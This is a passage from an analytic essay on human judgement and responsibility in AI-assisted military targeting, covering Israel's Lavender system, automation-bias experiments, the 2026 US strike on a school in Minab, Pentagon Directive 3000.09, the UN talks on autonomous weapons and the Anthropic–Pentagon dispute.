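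### The threshold, the list and the approval

Each reported strike involved a limit on civilian deaths, a list of names and an officer's approval. People set the limit, and most of the judgement about how much a civilian life counts was made in setting it. According to the officers, Lavender did not estimate how many civilian deaths were acceptable to kill a junior operative.

A calculation shows how much the limit on bystander deaths matters compared with the software's errors. Suppose there are 1,000 strikes on the homes of suspected junior operatives, each killing as many bystanders as the limit allows.

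| Rule and software | Strikes | Bystanders killed | Men killed by mistake | All civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 20, 10% of names wrong | 1,000 | 20,000 | 100 | 20,100 |
| Limit of 20, perfect list | 900 | 18,000 | 0 | 18,000 |
| Limit of 5, 10% of names wrong | 1,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |

A perfect list would prevent about a tenth of the deaths, while the lower limit would prevent about three-quarters. The example assumes the maximum number of civilian deaths, and the actual average was probably much lower, given that Israeli officers estimated two or three civilians killed per fighter over the whole war. Much of the public argument has been about Lavender's error rate, though in this example it matters far less than the limit people chose.

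The list also involved value judgements. Someone had to decide which people in the training data counted as members, whether that included, say, a policeman on the Hamas government's payroll, and how high a score put a person on the list. The figures below are invented.

| Lowest score on the list | Names | Wrong names | Error rate | Error rate among the names just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 5% |
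| 80 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 70 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 20% | 30% |

Lowering the bar from 80 to 70 adds 21,000 real members and 9,000 people who are not members. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much a missed fighter matters compared with a wrongly targeted civilian, which can't be determined by collecting more phone data. The overall error rate of 20 per cent also hides the 30 per cent error rate among the newly added names. A commander who asks only for more targets may lower the bar without noticing that he has made this trade-off.

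More names also make more strikes possible. Ben Daniel argues that the law applies to each attack separately, so each can look defensible even when the total number of deaths is enormous. A limit of 20 deaths per strike allows 2,000 deaths if the army can find 100 targets and 200,000 if it can find 10,000. Similar limits existed in earlier wars, but a shortage of targets restrained the bombing, even if nobody intended it to. The software removed that shortage and made this kind of limit far more dangerous.

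The officer's approval seems to have contributed the least. One officer told Abraham that his only contribution was to rubber-stamp the names. He did not set the limit, choose the cut-off score or examine the evidence against the man whose name he approved. He could still have refused, and the law gives a reason to refuse in doubtful cases, because it presumes that the person is a civilian.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that Lavender's list could have been a useful start if enough analysts had investigated each name. At half an hour per name, 100 analysts working eight hours a day could have checked all 37,000 names in a little over three weeks. Half an hour may not be enough, and trained analysts are scarce in a war, but the software did not require the 20-second reviews, which people chose for speed.

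### Experiments on people who receive a machine's advice

The officers' accounts fit what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The American cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook and his colleagues tested it in 2024 with a simulated decision to kill. More than 500 people took part in two experiments, some in a laboratory and the rest online. They saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol as an enemy or a civilian. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile at it.

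A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong, and had shown them pictures of children and air strike damage, which reminded them what a mistake would mean. The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to little better than chance.

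Lavender's output was not random, though, and following advice that is usually right is often sensible. Suppose that 90 of every 100 names the software lists are fighters, and that an officer who studies the evidence can tell a fighter from a civilian 70 per cent of the time. He will doubt 27 of the 90 fighters and 7 of the 10 civilians. The software is right about 27 of the 34 names he doubts, or 79 per cent, so an officer who only wants to be right as often as possible should ignore his doubts.

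Yet if he rejected every name he doubted, 63 fighters and 3 civilians would remain, and the error rate would fall from 10 per cent to about 4.5. He would spare 7 civilians and their families and lose 27 targets. Whether he should defer to the software therefore depends on how he weighs lost targets against civilian lives, as well as on accuracy. Holbrook's experiments can't show what an officer should do, but they suggest that many people would give up their doubts without considering the trade-off.

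In a 2024 experiment by Michael Horowitz and the political scientist Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. An officer who has taken a short training course might therefore be more likely to defer to the software than one who has had no training.

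*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied how responsible 274 online participants felt when supervising a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short flights, a problem such as bad weather arose, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a supposed AI system greyed out those it labelled unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the last flight, every action led to a crash.

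Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two or more. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible they felt. The restriction did not make people hold the developer more responsible. Participants with only one option also made better decisions, because the simulated AI did not remove the right option until the final flight, while those with more options could still choose a wrong one.

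Participants could also have rejected all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone. An Israeli officer had a more real choice, since rejecting a name would have kept a family alive. But it was closer to a pseudo-choice if he had no time to find out which names were wrong and his commanders wanted more targets every day.

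None of these participants was a trained targeting officer. Officers know more about their systems, have legal advisers and can be punished for mistakes. They also work long shifts under orders, and some of those in Gaza had just lost friends. One told Abraham, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Training doesn't always protect people from automation bias, since the US Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system. The experiments make it plausible that officers defer too much, but the effect could be larger or smaller among them, so Holbrook's two-thirds is not a reliable estimate for an army.

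### Who owns a decision that someone merely accepted

In 2024 the philosopher Jannik Zeiser argued that decision-support systems raise a different problem from the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described. A person using such a system clearly makes the decision, but the decision may not reflect that person's values. Zeiser calls this an "attributability gap".

He distinguishes accountability from attributability. A decision is attributable to a person if it expresses that person's own judgement about what matters. The argument can be put as follows:

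1. A decision to kill reflects value judgements, for example about how certain one must be that the target is a fighter.
2. A person owns the decision only if those judgements are his or her own.
3. Someone who merely accepts a system's output has not made them.
4. So that person does not own the decision, even if the law holds him or her accountable for it.

Zeiser thinks the problem is most obvious when software recommends an action but can also arise when software only supplies information. The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock similarly argues that a program that selects which reports a commander sees, and in what order, influences the decision without recommending anything. If the screen shows a man's phone contacts but not that he drives an ambulance, an officer can reason carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Woodcock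 and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak argue that Lavender violated the law of war.

Some testimony from Gaza fits the argument. Prospect's *The film that's dividing Israel* quotes an interviewee who apparently regarded the moral judgement as somebody else's job: "My role is entirely technical. I'm not supposed to express any moral opinion." *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026), a strongly polemical paper, claims that states benefit when responsibility is split among engineers, officers and politicians, because no one is then fully accountable for the killing and leaders can blame errors on the algorithm.

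But the gap is smaller than Zeiser's argument suggests, because people do own some parts of the decision. If the reported limit of 20 deaths was real, it expressed the judgement of the commanders who approved it, and they own it even if they never saw the names. Whoever chose the cut-off score owns the decision to accept a certain number of wrong names, as long as that person knew what the score meant. The judgement that a particular man was probably a fighter may belong to nobody, since with a learned model even the engineers may be unable to say which facts about him produced the score.

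The main objection to Zeiser is that signing without checking is also a decision. The officer who spent 20 seconds on a name and approved dozens a day knew about the 10 per cent error rate, so he made his own judgement that saving time was worth the risk of killing the wrong people. A doctor who signs prescriptions without reading them can't excuse a fatal one by saying that the computer chose the drug, because failing to read it was part of what he did wrong.

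This reply is convincing about blame, but it doesn't quite restore ownership in Zeiser's sense, because the officer judged the whole batch of names and not the family in a particular house. If relatives asked him why he had killed the family, he could only answer that the software was usually right. Commanders who told officers that they didn't need to check the evidence deserve more of the blame than he does, because they made that choice for everyone and could have changed it. An officer who obeyed them under pressure, three weeks after a massacre, has a partial excuse.

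Armies could test whether officers exercise any judgement when they approve names. If a list has an error rate of 10 per cent and officers reject only 1 per cent of the names, they are missing at least nine errors in ten. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting false images of weapons into the scans. An army could add the names of people it knows to be civilians to the list and record how many its officers approve, as long as it removed those names before anyone planned a strike.

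## The strike on the Minab school in 2026

In Gaza, officers reportedly accepted up to 20 bystander deaths for each junior target. When US missiles hit a primary school in Iran on 28 February 2026, the planners may have expected no civilian deaths, because their records still listed the building as part of a military base.

### The strike and the death tolls

The United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran that morning. The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a southern town of about 80,000 people, taught 403 children on two floors, according to *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in ABC Color. Military Times reported that the school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force.

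A United Nations Human Rights Council fact-finding mission later examined the strike. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), from the small activist outlet YAC News, quotes the mission's findings. The mission identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile and counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved, and killed many of them.

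The mission called the interval between the two hits brief, but Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions reports of about 40 minutes. The difference matters for the duty to cancel an attack, because someone might have learned in 40 minutes that the first missile had hit a school, but probably not in one or two minutes.

Nobody has produced a final count of the dead, according to an Associated Press report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In the first days, Iran's ambassador in Geneva said that 150 students had died, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Iranian state media later put the total at 168, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited "a reported 168" in March (OHCHR, *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights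 Volker Türk statement*, 2026). Iran's Press TV still used that total in November and said it included 123 children, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

The itemised counts are lower. EFE lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, or 156 people. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, attributes the same total to Minab's prosecutor and reports that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, fifteen of them six years old. YAC News gives at least 156. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that only sources linked to the Iranian government had confirmed any figure, and asked what boys were doing in a girls' school. EFE's count includes 73 boys and 47 girls, so the school evidently taught both, although many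 reports call it a girls' school.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The building had once stood inside the Revolutionary Guard compound. According to Military Times, satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating it from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016. The fullest account of what followed is Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times and is based partly on interviews with officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Builders seem to have finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

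In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database military planners use for targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, then used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data to create the target coordinates, according to a New York Times report that Middle East Eye summarised.

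The site next went into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines data from more than 150 sources, such as satellite images, radar and drone video, and helps officers choose targets and weapons. It also contains Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents.

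Officers entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. People still had to review the resulting targets, but US forces hit more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours.

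The officials told Bloomberg that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, partly because the teams had been cut and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the specialists in planning. The Biden administration had built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. They mapped where civilians lived and worked around a target, estimated how many would be present and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the teams, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Their reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether reviewers would have raised questions about the school.

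Commanders may also have had more direct warnings. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, officials told CNN that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets, and that this led directly to the strike.

### People, software or both

The former military officials Albergotti interviewed for the news site Semafor in March blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. In their account, the site was a fixed target that the US had probably listed long before the war, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in the satellite images. The school had a website, and Reuters found the school listed in an Iranian business directory.

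In September, the officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry put more of the blame on how people had used the software. They said some Centcom personnel had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why the personnel expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

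Palantir's claim that Maven worked as designed and the inquiry officials' claim that officers trusted it to do something it was not designed to do can both be true. People made the wrong entry and failed to correct it for years. Some of their colleagues then assumed that the software would detect such mistakes, which is a form of automation bias.

The September account deserves more weight on what happened inside Centcom because its sources worked on the inquiry, while Semafor's were partly describing how the military normally selects targets. But all these officials spoke anonymously, and members of an armed force may benefit from sharing the blame with a supplier.

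### The UN mission's finding

The fact-finding mission published its report on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a missile that missed the base.

The UN mission found that US forces meant to hit the building, but did not conclude that they knew it was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, summarised this as a finding that the US had "intentionally targeted a school building", which can mislead readers on that point. The mission faulted US forces for failing to do everything feasible to verify that the building was military. It described this failure as worse than negligence, because the US had been "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting something civilian,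 according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

The warnings that CNN reported would support the finding if they reached the people who approved the target. If they reached other people, the armed forces as a whole had the knowledge, but perhaps no one who had it also had the power to stop the strike. That might be enough to hold a state responsible, but a criminal court has to convict a person. Recklessness may also fall short of what the International Criminal Court normally requires.

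The report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

### A calculation without the children

Kunduz, the US thresholds and the reported limits in Gaza all raised the question of how many civilian deaths were acceptable in striking a target. That question may never have come up at Minab, because the US method for estimating casualties covers civilian buildings near the target, and a school recorded as the target itself would not be counted among them.

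Let the military value of a Revolutionary Guard facility be 10 units and *w* the weight of one civilian death. According to the old record,

expected value of the strike = 10 − (0 × *w*) = 10

A planner who thought a child's life worth a million units would get the same answer as one who thought it worth nothing. According to the facts, using the count of 156 deaths and the mission's finding that nobody used the school for military purposes,

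value of the strike = 0 − 156*w*

The result is negative for anyone who gives civilian deaths any weight. Experts who disagree by a factor of ten about proportionality would agree about Minab if they had the right inputs. The arithmetic in the first sum is correct, and a program that applied it would be choosing rationally, but it would recommend killing the children for no military gain.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished between an act being wrong given all the facts, wrong given what the person believed, and wrong given what the available evidence supported. The Minab strike was plainly wrong given the facts. Given what the planners seem to have believed, it may have been an ordinary attack on a military building, leaving aside whether the US should have gone to war.

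The third sense is closest to the standard of the reasonable commander. The evidence that the building was a school was strong, but it was scattered across old images, a website and an analyst's note. The commander who approved the target may have seen only a file that listed the building as military. Whether the strike was wrong on the evidence therefore depends on whether he should have asked how old the file was. He probably should have asked before bombing a fixed building on a list compiled over many years.

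The mission said the US had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The planners may therefore have had a more specific reason for the attack than an old label. They may also have estimated casualties among people nearby, such as the clinic's staff. Even so, it would not follow that anyone had weighed the lives of 403 pupils who were missing from the record.

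### How much checking a life is worth

A planner can rarely be certain that a record is current, so she also has to decide whether to check it. Suppose that one record in 100 is out of date and that the building it describes now holds 150 civilians, all of whom a strike would kill. Let *c* be the military cost of the delay while someone checks, and assume that the check always finds the truth. Then

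expected value of striking at once = (0.99 × 10) − (0.01 × 150*w*) = 9.9 − 1.5*w*

expected value of checking first = (0.99 × 10) − *c* = 9.9 − *c*

With a weight of 1, striking at once is worth 8.4 units, but checking first is still better if the loss from delay is less than 1.5 units, or 15 per cent of the target's value. With a weight of 0.1, that loss must be less than 1.5 per cent for checking to be better.

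The exchange rate between civilian lives and military gains therefore matters even when the record shows no civilians. Perhaps nobody weighed these particular children against a naval facility, but officials who order a faster campaign or cut the staff who check targets do decide how much risk to unknown civilians is acceptable. Those decisions include much of the value judgement that was missing from the target file, and officials make them long before an attack, when they have time to think.

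The cuts also reduced how quickly targets could be checked. If checking a target takes two hours, ten specialists working ten hours a day would need 20 days to check 1,000 targets, and one would need 200. Since the US had compiled its list over decades, the full team could have done much of this work before anyone planned a war.

A high tempo also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible for the strike on the school. In a slower campaign, commanders could have paused the other attacks that relied on old records while they looked for the cause. With more than 1,000 targets in a day, many of those attacks would already have happened.

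The strongest military argument for speed is that officials wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond and perhaps kill Americans or other civilians. That is a good reason to attack missile launchers quickly, because they can move, but a weaker reason to attack a building whose file is years old. Leaving Minab off the first day's list would have removed one target in 1,000, which would have mattered little unless the report about the senior commander made the strike urgent.

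The analyst had noticed changes in 2019, but the analyst's note never reached the targeting database. Others reportedly warned commanders that their intelligence was old, but the warnings did not delay the strike. Verification also failed, because reviewers who looked only at the file could confirm only that the target matched its description there. A standing rule could have required a fresh image of any fixed target with an old record. Without such a rule, an officer who wanted to hold a target back had to slow down a campaign that his superiors wanted to speed up.

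### Better automated checking

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Software could have compared satellite images from different years or searched the internet for the school's name. It could have noticed a football pitch where the file described a military facility without understanding the value of a child's life. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

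This is a good argument for automated checks, but they also have limits. Military Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old and concern recognising objects in images, so they can't show how well the new function works, but they are a reason to expect some errors.

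Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are out of date, and a program catches nine of them but also flags 5 per cent of the current ones. It would flag about 59 targets. If each took two hours to check, ten specialists could check them all in about 12 hours, but one specialist would need nearly 12 working days. The program would make careful checking possible even in a fast campaign, but only if the armed forces kept enough specialists and let them hold back the flagged targets until they had been checked.

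The program would not flag the tenth bad record, and officers might then trust that record more than if no program had checked it. Some Centcom personnel apparently trusted Maven in this way before it could check records at all. The Pentagon could also have taken the simpler step of connecting the analyst's system to the main database, and the 2019 note might then have reached someone who could remove the target.

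### Who has answered for the strike

Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former Centcom intelligence director, told a panel in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible". By late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings, according to ABC Color.

| Who could answer | Reported part in the strike | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | Left the old classification in the targeting database | No published findings about their conduct |
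| Centcom's commanders | Created the coordinates, approved the target and reportedly ignored warnings | No published findings; Centcom received the inquiry's results in April |
| The Trump administration, including Hegseth | Demanded a huge opening assault and cut the civilian-harm teams | The White House rejected the UN mission's report |
| Palantir | Supplied Maven | Denied fault and added new checks; the Pentagon made Maven an official long-term programme |
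| The United States | Carried out the strike | Has not publicly accepted responsibility; faces lawsuits |

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, ordered the inquiry into his own command's strike, but a general from outside Centcom led the inquiry. Cooper told Congress in May that the damage to the school correlated with a US attack. President Trump had at first blamed Iran, and in July he said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Members of Congress had demanded the findings the day before he said this (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September said the report had been nearly complete for months.

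As of early July, military leaders had also not ordered the fuller intelligence review that would normally follow such a strike. One of CNN's sources said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director lost his job after the press reported the assessment. Another source said the review could not take place at the same time as the independent inquiry.

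Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the US to investigate the strike as a war crime. According to Sputnik, Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the US and four European countries and is considering going to the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the US is a member of that court, so Iran would first have to accept its jurisdiction. State immunity usually prevents a country's courts from ruling on what another state's armed forces did in a war. Crootof's proposal that states should pay for unlawful harm by autonomous weapons would not help the families either, because people formally chose this target.

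On 24 November a court in Tehran held the first hearing in a civil case in which relatives are seeking compensation from the US. A father who lost his son Alí told EFE that he wants Trump to apologise and stand trial. He also wants to know how and why a country with the best missiles, radars and satellites came to attack the school. The Pentagon's unpublished report probably contains much of the answer.

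## Rules that require human judgement, in Washington and Geneva

A person approved the target at Minab, and officers approved the names in Gaza. Those approvals would have satisfied a rule that a human must make the decision. The Pentagon's policy and the United Nations talks are more demanding because they call for human judgement or control over the use of force. But governments have not agreed on how much a person must know or consider before an approval counts as a judgement.

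### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under its central clause, designers must make sure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The clause covers both autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

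The directive also sets more concrete engineering requirements. The armed forces must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for further input. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. This requirement might have helped the tactical director whose order set off a Patriot launch in 2003.

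Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the forces receive them. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this description. The exemption is understandable, since an incoming missile carries nobody and leaves little time to think. But Patriot misidentified crewed aircraft as missiles in 2003, so limiting a weapon to objects protects people only if it can distinguish crewed objects from uncrewed ones. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

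### What the directive leaves open

The US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. On the official reading, people can exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who switches on a sentry gun for an afternoon might therefore meet the requirement.

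Some flexibility makes sense, since a weapon used in a town needs more supervision than one that intercepts torpedoes at sea. But the rule states no minimum, so it is hard to name a weapon that would clearly break it. Michael Horowitz, who was running the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities when the 2023 version appeared, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

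The clause is also about design, so a weapon that allows its commander to exercise judgement can pass even if he doesn't do so when using it. A separate clause requires whoever authorises or operates the weapon to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, but again leaves the amount of care open.

The directive's biggest gap is its scope, which excludes mines, cyber operations and any system that is not itself a weapon. Lavender and the Maven Smart System produced targets but did not fire weapons, so an identical Israeli directive would not clearly have forbidden approving one of Lavender's names in 20 seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends closing this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

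### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. One of his aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a quick revision could endanger American troops and their allies if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

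The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 wording appears to remain in force. The secretary must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, but this duty doesn't let them block it. A Senate committee has approved more detailed rules, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate draft's chances as uncertain.

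Rules also need people to apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. KJZZ also reports that the office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The workload will probably grow, because the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous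 Warfare Command*).

### Judgement, control and responsibility in the UN talks

The international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of governmental experts. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles.

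*Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, Cottier's 2023 report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, describes a two-tier European proposal. States would recognise that weapons operating completely outside human control are already unlawful, and would regulate other weapons with some autonomy. By December 2025 the expert group had its own draft, which the philosopher Davidovic quotes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026). The group's final report, which went to the members in autumn 2026, sets out "elements for an instrument".

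| Text | On judgement and control | On responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law |
| European two-tier proposal | "appropriate human control" throughout the system's life | People remain responsible at all times, and nobody may transfer that responsibility to a machine |
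| UN expert group | "context-appropriate human judgment and control" (draft of December 2025) | People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines (2019 principles) |

A person can exercise judgement over an attack without having control of it, or the reverse. A commander who fires a missile with a ten-minute flight may have judged the attack carefully but has no control once the missile is in the air. An officer with a stop button has control, but he exercises no judgement if he can't tell what the weapon is attacking. The group's draft called for both, and required them to ensure that the weapon's effects comply with the law, including the proportionality rule. The US clause requires only that the design make judgement possible.

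"Context-appropriate" is still about as vague as "appropriate". All three texts also assign responsibility to people without explaining who should answer for an error that dozens of people contributed to, as happened with Patriot.

Cottier argues that at least some human control is indispensable because people base judgements of proportionality on values and on their reading of the situation "rather than on numbers or technical indicators". That supports the claim that a person must decide how many civilian lives a given military gain can justify. It doesn't settle when they must decide, since Cottier says that people can exercise control while developing a weapon, when activating it or during the attack. Arkin's table of limits would be an example of control during development. Cottier thinks intervention during an attack may also be necessary, which would help in cases like the train at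 Grdelica.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Convention's members met from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that a binding protocol remains possible. But the members did not agree to negotiate one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to, and had hoped for a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

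Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Afghan agency Khaama Press. The Convention works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

Supporters of a treaty want to act before armies come to depend on these weapons. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations jointly warned of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability.

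The Red Cross saw the outcome as a missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. When it adopted this position in 2021, it argued that users can't keep an unpredictable weapon's effects within the law. Its objection to weapons that target people was mainly ethical.

The United States has long argued in Geneva that the law of war already applies to these weapons and that a new treaty would be premature. In another 2018 paper it added that autonomy can reduce civilian harm, for example by making strikes more accurate. Russia has also called existing law sufficient and objected that nobody can clearly separate military autonomy from useful civilian technology.

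The American point about accuracy is a good reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but the Red Cross isn't proposing such a ban. Accuracy is a weaker reason to reject all binding rules, since a treaty could permit the more accurate weapons and still require a minimum level of human control. The claim that existing law is enough would be more convincing if states agreed on what that law requires of someone who activates such a weapon.

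Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere. In October 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call for an instrument. The Convention has 128 members, so at least 35 of the 163 are outside it. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines came about after some governments grew dissatisfied with the weaker limits available under the Convention. The United States and Russia never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise fail to bind the armies that have the most of these weapons.

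### Unreliable machines and machines that should never decide

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Claude's developer, helps to separate two objections to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a risk to the national-security supply chain.

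Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, and that it objected to surveillance on the grounds of fundamental rights. Better technology could therefore remove its stated objection to the weapons, but not its objection to surveillance.

Someone who holds that no machine should decide to kill has a different objection. Suppose, for example, that human crews wrongly attack civilians in 4 of every 100 strikes, a model acting alone does so in 10 today, and a better model will do so in 2.

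| Objection | The model with 10 wrong attacks | The model with 2 wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Models are too unreliable | Forbid it | Permit it, and perhaps prefer it to the crews |
| No machine should decide to kill | Forbid it | Forbid it, at the price of 2 more wrong attacks per 100 strikes |

The objection about reliability can be tested, although someone still has to decide which error rate is acceptable. The objection of principle needs a moral argument, such as Heyns's appeal to dignity or the demand by Purves and his co-authors that people kill for the right reasons. The latter argument is less absolute than the objection in the second row of the table. The Red Cross's proposal includes both kinds of objection. Its ban on unpredictable weapons would cover fewer weapons as engineers made them more predictable, but the same improvements would not narrow its ban on weapons that target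 people.

The Pentagon also worried about reliability, arguing that a model with built-in restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. It objected, too, to a private company dictating how the armed forces operate. That objection has some merit, because voters can't remove a company's executives. But a supplier that believes its product will kill the wrong people has a good reason not to sell it for that use. Anthropic's restriction also allowed other military uses, including Claude's role in Maven.

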